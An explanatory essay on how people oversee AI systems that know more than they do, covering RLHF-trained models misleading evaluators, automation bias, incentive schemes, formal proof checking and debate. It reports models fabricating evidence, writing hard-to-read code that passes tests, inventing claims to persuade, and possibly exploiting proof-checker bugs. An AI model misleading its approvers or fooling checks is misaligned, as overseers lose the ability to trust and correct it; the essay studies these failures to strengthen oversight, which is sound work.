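In the first version, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have made them more accurate. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent about as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so inattention doesn't explain the change.

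This result is less secure than its many citations suggest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

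Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second version with a newer model, the full passages and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two versions. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as a realistic feature of the design, because people often lack the time to check a long source.

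The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But it makes the experiment more relevant to an approver who knows less than the AI, since a reward model that never saw the passage is like a physician who cannot see why a diagnosis is right. The comparison is imperfect because the language model also lacked the facts and could hardly have learned to answer correctly. An AI with more context than its approver could earn approval by being right, but whether it did would depend on how much easier it was to be persuasive.

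Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid annotators' ratings from user feedback, which they say has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. An approver who works with an AI every day is closer to a user than to a paid annotator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that harmful, targeted behaviour could emerge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked, including unverified claims.

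In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models almost entirely for changing someone's mind. Small language models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court and had to persuade a juror, played by another AI model, using only the evidence supplied. When the juror initially put the probability of conviction at 10%, training increased the number of fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six. Logical appeals were also persuasive, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications, so not all of them were deliberate. Fabrication also increased in two other settings, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Combining guidance on honest strategies with penalties for dishonest ones gave the best balance between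 persuasion and honesty.

An AI juror may be easier to fool than a person. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model to imitate persuasive texts made it change people's attitudes more, but a further stage of training on preferences added nothing. This is some evidence against assuming that any training on preferences makes a model more persuasive, though the researchers did not preregister the study, and changing someone's attitude is not the same as getting them to approve a false claim.

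The danger is greatest when a model is trained on approvals from people who cannot check what they approve. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct, and those models misled people far less often. A hospital that wants to improve its diagnostic system should therefore send the developer laboratory results, where it has them, rather than physicians' signatures.

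An AI can also argue for its proposal while the approver is deciding. Anthropic protects its automated check on Claude Code from this influence by giving it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The check performed worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. A physician could likewise look at the scan and the test results before reading the system's argument for histoplasmosis. But if she knows much less than the system, she may need that argument to make sense of the results.

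## Why approvers stop looking as the AI improves

Approvers can miss errors because they aren't looking carefully or because they don't know enough to recognise them. Better AI tends to make both problems worse. When a system makes fewer mistakes, an approver gains less by looking for them and gets less practice at recognising them.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who monitor automated industrial processes. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while a novice's output swings around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be little better than a novice when she has to take over. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring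 to acting. It also quotes Bainbridge's remark that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. For example, a physician who sees only the patients the system finds difficult may lose her sense of what an ordinary chest infection looks like.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for how much practice people need to stay able to work without the AI, and credits the result to Singh and colleagues. In this model, people forget a little with every case they leave to the AI. They learn from the cases they work themselves, but only when the AI gets those cases wrong. To keep their skill constant, they must work at least this share of all cases:

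$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast they forget. If φ is ten times γ, people must work 50% of cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, 91% when it fails in 1%, and 99% when it fails in 0.1%. For radiology, the paper estimates the share at more than 90%, which would leave a department with little benefit from its AI.

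These shares are probably too high, because people also learn something from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* allows for this and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. But it rises much less. If people learn a tenth as much from a correct output as from a failure, the share in the same example goes from 34% to 48% as the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, and it never exceeds 50%. A hospital that bought the system to save time would still have to do a lot of work unaided.

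### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring. They listed workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect this monitoring. Anthropic's testers may have shown automation bias when they refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more prompts.

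Even an approver who reads everything can easily miss rare errors. Suppose an odd combination of test results appears in 60% of the system's wrong orders and 3% of its correct ones. If 10% of all orders are wrong, an order with this warning sign has a 69% chance of being wrong, and the physician should refuse it. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 17%, and at 0.1% to 2%. A physician who refuses an order only when it is more likely wrong than right will therefore stop acting on the sign as the system improves. She will then catch a smaller share of the errors, although she is as alert and knowledgeable as before.

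She may well be right to ignore the sign. At an error rate of 0.1%, refusing every order with the sign would block 50 correct orders for each wrong one. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong order did more than 50 times as much harm as refusing a correct one.

### Oversight that degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make all this worse, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission while producing plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. In one study they review, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies linked long use of automation to weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance.

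Mitchell and colleagues add that training an AI on a tired overseer's approvals can create a feedback loop, because the training favours confident, easy-to-skim summaries, which make the next overseer less careful.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues presents no new data, and some of its evidence is indirect, including developers' own reports and brain recordings from people writing essays with a language model. The evidence that overseers disengage is stronger than the evidence that they permanently lose their abilities. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan of many steps while an agent carries it out. This seems right about individuals, though an organisation could adapt by changing what it asks them to approve.

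They recommend combining several remedies, including breaks, regular practice without AI, and giving the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from a yes. They also suggest that approvers record their own view before seeing the AI's, and that employers plant known errors to see who catches them. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

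### The cost of keeping someone attentive

Inattention can also be a sensible response to how an employer rewards people. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a worker who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She gains a reward for a correct answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and bears a cost if she does the work herself. If she is rational, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

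$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{own}} - \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{reward} + \text{penalty}}$$

where each P is a probability of being right. If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort costs 0.2, a worker who would be right 90% of the time will accept answers from an AI that is right only 80% of the time. She knows that she is the better judge, but the improvement isn't worth the effort to her.

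An approver may stop checking completely while the AI still makes mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how carefully to verify an AI's output. With the payoffs from the paper's illustrative example, a worker of middling ability catches 58% of errors when the AI is wrong 35% of the time, but only 21% when it is wrong 10% of the time. Below an error rate of about 6%, checking is no longer worth the effort and she catches none. A worker twice as good at verification would keep checking until the error rate fell to about 3%.

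Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They call this problem for employers the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational firm may then delay adopting better AI, or stop checking and accept occasional failures. It may even prefer a less reliable system because that keeps its staff engaged.

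Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, the AI errs with probability p, and a worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, she catches a share e of the errors, and the effort costs her e²/2. If she earns R for each correct item, her expected gain per item is

$$R\,\bigl(1 - p(1-e)\bigr) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

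This is greatest when e = Rp. To hold her effort at 0.5, the employer must therefore set R at 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct item | Employer's cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | about 1 million |

The worker's effort costs her only 0.125 per item in every row. Nearly all her pay is for answers that the AI got right without her.

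Yin and colleagues prove that any scheme in which pay rises linearly with accuracy has this problem, including random spot checks, because the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated rules, such as a large bonus for near-perfect accuracy, don't remove it, because pay for workers who care only about their average earnings must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). This also grows without limit, but far more slowly. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/p) triples while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

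The proof for complicated rules applies to a single rule that must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do much better. At a rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for each mistake-free batch of 1,000 items would also hold effort at 0.5, at an average cost of only 0.50 per item. But the worker would miss the bonus on 39% of batches, and the employer would have to know the right answer to all 1,000 items, while an employer who could find those answers cheaply would have little need for an approver.

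### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper solution: planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If a share ρ of items contain planted errors and the bonus is b, the worker in the simple model chooses an effort of ρb. Planting errors in 5% of items with a bonus of 10 therefore holds her effort at 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, so the bonuses cost 0.25 per item on average, however rarely the AI errs. The employer also has to pay for creating the planted errors.

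Planted errors also make it reasonable to act on a warning sign. If 0.1% of orders are genuinely wrong and another 5% are planted errors, an order that shows the odd test results has about a 50% chance of being wrong or planted, compared with 2% if there were no planted errors. However, the physician would still refuse about 50 correct orders for each genuine error she caught this way, so the hospital would need a quick way to recheck the orders she refuses.

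Planting errors works only if the person planting them knows the right answer. A hospital could reuse old cases in which the system was wrong and a laboratory later identified the infection. Nobody can do this for questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether a company chose the best strategy.

Plants must also resemble real errors. If approvers can always recognise a plant, they have no reason to put effort into anything else. If an ordinary item merely seems less likely to be a plant, they put less effort into it. In the example, an approver who thinks the chance is 4% instead of 5% lowers her effort on that item from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues recommend using the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural because they are real. But only mistakes that somebody found can be reused. If everyone has missed a certain kind of error, it never becomes a plant, and the bonus trains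 approvers to look for other kinds.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers who behaved much as the model assumes. Those workers never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A real approver could catch every planted error by refusing everything, so an employer would also have to count wrong refusals.

### Physicians and a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial of whether physicians notice when an AI system starts to fail. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians) classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90% for the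 first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and zero for the last ten. With those last ten, they also showed a picture of the heart sound from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others had to classify the sound themselves first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Researchers call this second procedure a cognitive forcing technique, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend a version of it.

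Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the recommendation didn't help, as participants who did so were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

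The participants who judged first had listened to each recording, and their unaided accuracy didn't decline over the four blocks, so neither inattention nor ignorance explains this result well. But their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, and from the second block on, final answers were less accurate than these unaided first judgements. Some participants evidently replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them, because when someone who is right three times in four disagrees with a system that is right 96% of the time, the system is usually right. Their mistake was to keep relying on the 96% figure after it stopped being accurate.

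Their own answers contained the evidence that it no longer held. A participant who was right three times in four would disagree with the AI on about three of the ten recordings in the first block and on seven or eight in the last. People are poor at keeping such counts in their heads, but software that records their first judgements can do so easily. Judging first may therefore be more useful to a hospital that monitors the system than to the physician who has to decide.

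The trial was small and artificial. Participants never met a patient, the blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems deteriorate until every answer is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. But busy physicians would probably find a slower decline even harder to notice.

### Refusing too often

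In the first block of the same trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants who used it were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues relate this to an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* also reports that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

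An experiment on hiring found both too much trust in AI and too little. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to select for mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from the candidates' test results. Recruiters received either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which.

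Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system, and judged more accurately. The difference in accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that included their confidence, but weaker in a count of right and wrong decisions. Much of the weaker system's benefit came from experienced recruiters, because they were more willing to depart from its advice. With the perfect system, the same habit made them less accurate than inexperienced recruiters. Deliberately using a worse AI to keep people alert is therefore risky. It helps only if they can correct its additional mistakes, and the recruiters with the perfect system did best.

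Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to think for themselves. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. A second group earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they chose to classify the image themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 for classifying the image themselves when the AI had low confidence.

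| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where humans usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Paying for independent work on every image greatly reduced reliance on the AI but made the answers slightly worse. Many participants chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus improved accuracy by more than seven points on images where people had an advantage, but by only one point overall. It also reduced reliance on images where the AI was better, from 73% to 52%. The targeted bonus's benefit depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, because participants get no bonus for checking an answer the AI is confident about.

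### What better incentives and interfaces can repair

Most failures of attention have some remedy. Planted errors, shorter shifts or fewer requests can help an approver who has stopped reading, and practising without the AI can help one whose skill is fading. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could have noticed the problem from a running count of disagreements, and a targeted bonus can direct effort to the cases where a person is likely to help. These remedies take time and money, and some, such as having approvers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, may not work as well as hoped.

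None of them gives an approver knowledge she lacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and an approver who used to examine 17% of all proposals starts to examine every one. The table compares two such approvers. One rejects 80% of the bad proposals she examines and 4% of the good ones. The other rejects 12% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones.

| Approver | Share examined | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals refused |
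|---|---|---|---|
| Usually recognises an error | 17% | 1.4 | 7 |
| Usually recognises an error | 100% | 8 | 40 |
| Can hardly recognise an error | 17% | 0.2 | 17 |
| Can hardly recognise an error | 100% | 1.2 | 99 |

Full attention makes the capable approver much more useful, though it also leads to about five wrongly refused proposals for each additional error caught. For the approver who can hardly recognise an error, it leads to about 82. A hospital that paid its physician to think harder about histoplasmosis could therefore end up with more untreated patients and almost as many wrong prescriptions, unless it also gave her better ways to check the diagnosis.

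## How a weaker party can check a stronger one

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it, so an approver has a way to catch mistakes by a system that knows more than she does. For example, a physician who could not have diagnosed histoplasmosis herself can still confirm it if a laboratory grows the fungus from the patient's sample.

In arithmetic, for example, finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. With numbers of several hundred digits, finding the factors by published methods can take ordinary computers longer than anyone could wait, while multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second. The checker doesn't need to know how the other party found the factors, whether it is honest or how often it has been right before, so she doesn't need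 the evidence about experts that Goldman's novice has to collect.

### Questions the other party cannot predict

Many claims have no short proof like the pair of factors that shows a number is composite. For some of these claims, computer scientists use an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover she doesn't trust.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims that he can tell them apart. She hides both behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He will always know if he can tell them apart, but otherwise he has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If he answers correctly in all 20 rounds, she can be almost certain that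 the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

The method works because the claim is precise and the friend cannot predict her questions. If he could see behind her back, he would pass the test even with two identical balls. The result supports only the claim she tested. She hasn't learned which ball is red, or even that the balls differ in colour, since he may be telling them apart by a scratch.

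Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) state the two general requirements in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct answer, and sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a small probability of convincing her of a wrong one. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

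The classical methods need access to the inner workings of every step, which nobody has when a step depends on human judgement. Guan and colleagues give the example of training an AI to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and decide which laws the company has broken. No efficient method can verify every computation of this kind, so Guan and colleagues consider only robust computations, whose result would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. The AI supplies its answer to every judgement, and the verifier compares a random sample with what a human would say. If the result is wrong, more than that small share of the answers must be wrong. If the share is 5%, a sample of 60 will contain none of the wrong answers less than 5% of the time.

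An AI that knew which answers the verifier would sample could pass by getting only those right. Guan and colleagues prevent this by having the verifier save the AI's state and restore it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. In their experiment, a program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The verifier needed about 76 judgements from this program, compared with up to 67 million for redoing the largest computation, and had about a one in a trillion chance of being fooled.

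By the sampling arithmetic above, 76 judgements can give that much certainty only if a wrong result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong. Legal work is often much less robust, because one email among hundreds of pages can prove that a company broke the law.

### A proof too long to read

In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person could read in full. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small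 program called the kernel checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Alpöge released no version of the claimed proof for human readers. He said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The day after the release, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, answered yes to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

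| Question | How people answered it for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the statements and found them the same |
| Is the proof valid, without exploiting a bug in the checker? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

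Only the first question required knowledge of number theory, and only enough to understand the conjecture. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to make it easier to prove.

Computers did the rest of the checking. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumption. A second checker, nanoda, examined nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. One run took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

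None of these people had to follow the argument. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, leaving their full proofs to the Lean code. So mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true before anyone had a complete explanation of why.

The knowledge gap here was enormous, but it hardly affected the decision to accept the proof. People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what they intended and whether the checkers were sound, and they could be wrong about either.

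### Approving the statement

A specification defines what a correct result must satisfy. For a Lean proof, it is the formal statement of the theorem. Specifications are easy to get wrong, as Buzzard shows with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

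People would soon notice that particular mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs. Other theorems are much harder to state. When Buzzard wrote his post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library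 written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is reasonable, since a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a successful proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier.

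People can also approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who learns only that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume that a computer has confirmed the main result.

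Torres describes a similar problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where researchers found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. The theorem may still be true, but the computer has not checked the argument that people read.

### Approving the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that starting with any positive whole number and repeatedly halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

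Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the false proof too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares such checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only people using an old version of nanoda would have been fooled by both. His reply seems right, but it shows that a second checker is useful only if somebody maintains it.

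Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. De Moura (2026) describes one, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The official kernel checked that proof, so anyone who relies on the proof still trusts the older program to some extent. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to recur.

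Claude helped find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, so the prover and one of the checkers might share a blind spot. This matters less because other checkers written by people, including nanoda, also accepted the proof. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. An approver who relies on a checker should still expect more capable systems to be better at finding the checker's bugs, whether or not anyone asks them to.

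### Correct results that nobody can explain

A proof can be correct without giving anyone the understanding that mathematicians usually want from it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. Its *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the reasons for studying them.

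Authors submitting to STOC may use AI and may submit at most five papers each, under their own names. They must also submit a video in which an author explains the work. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the authors' own understanding. The instructions don't allow an AI to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

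So the conference could reject a correct proof of an important theorem. Besides collecting true theorems, the conference is a place for researchers to learn from one another, and authors who cannot answer basic questions contribute little to that. The rules are also meant to limit the number of papers. The previous two conferences each received about 800, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

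An approver has to know whether she needs a correct result or an explanation. A formal proof is enough for an engineer who only needs to know that a sorting program puts every list in order. But if her team will have to change the program next year, someone probably needs to understand how it works.

### Debate

Some questions, such as which treatment is best for this man, can't be stated formally in Lean. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for such questions called debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger AI systems.

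*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One AI writes the change and a second, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The first AI goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic objects to a step that relies on a library of existing code, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

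Each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller claim. If every claim depends on ten smaller ones and the debaters narrow the dispute six times, the full argument has a million smallest claims, and the judge checks one of them. That check is enough if a critic who knew of a flaw anywhere in the argument would have led her to it. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could correctly settle very complex problems this way, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power.

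The proof depends on at least one debater arguing for the truth. Developers hope to ensure this by training each side to expose the other's mistakes, but two copies of one model may share a mistake that neither can detect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) constructs proofs that don't require a truthful side, and Guan and colleagues built their method to reduce the computation such proofs need. Both methods apply only to certain kinds of computation, such as robust ones.

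### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates the "obfuscated arguments problem". Suppose an AI supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack. If it has to choose at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and otherwise it loses the debate. The dishonest side doesn't need to know where the error is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

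One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, including answers to every plausible criticism. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read everything.

Prover-estimator debate changes what the critic has to do:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each of them a probability of being true.
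3. Alice picks one and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, and Bob wins if Alice cannot reliably find probabilities that are wrong.

In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob no longer has to find the error. He can assign the steps probabilities low enough to make the conclusion look doubtful. To win, Alice has to show that one of those probabilities is too low, which she can't do reliably if she doesn't know where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with little more computing power than she uses.

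The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99% probability of being true, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%, but if each has 99.9%, it has 90%. Human judgements are rarely exact enough to tell 99% from 99.9%. The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. For software, this could mean showing that a change passes many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive.

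The method therefore accepts a higher false alarm rate in order to catch more bad arguments. That is a drawback in an emergency department, where refusing the right drug can also kill. (The original definition of stability also contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and corrected it.)

### What happens when people judge

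The theory assumes that the judge gets the final small question right, so its value depends on how real judges behave. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the experiments published by 2024, which had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, but less when the judge could see it too. This suggests that some of the benefit came from giving the judge missing evidence rather than from helping the judge reason better. An approver with less context than the AI is often in the position where debate helped most.

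Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, where the judge sees everything. Weaker AI models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with or without criticism from a second copy of the stronger model. Criticism helped significantly in three of the five pairs of models, where it reduced the share of incorrect answers that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the other two pairs, the judge did much less checking once a critic was involved and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

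People can also stop checking when an AI gives them its opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority answer for just these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

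Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on those sentences. Some saw only its search results and the passages it quoted as evidence. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for raters without help.

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy in these cases, but the drop was not statistically significant. Showing raters two opposing arguments, a short form of debate, neither helped nor hurt. Evidence seems to have worked best because raters could use it without deciding how far to trust the system. Combining the AI's confident answers with the answers of raters who saw only evidence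 brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The benefit of evidence did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, now more practised, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A hospital that adopted the best display from one trial would therefore have to test it again as its physicians gained experience.

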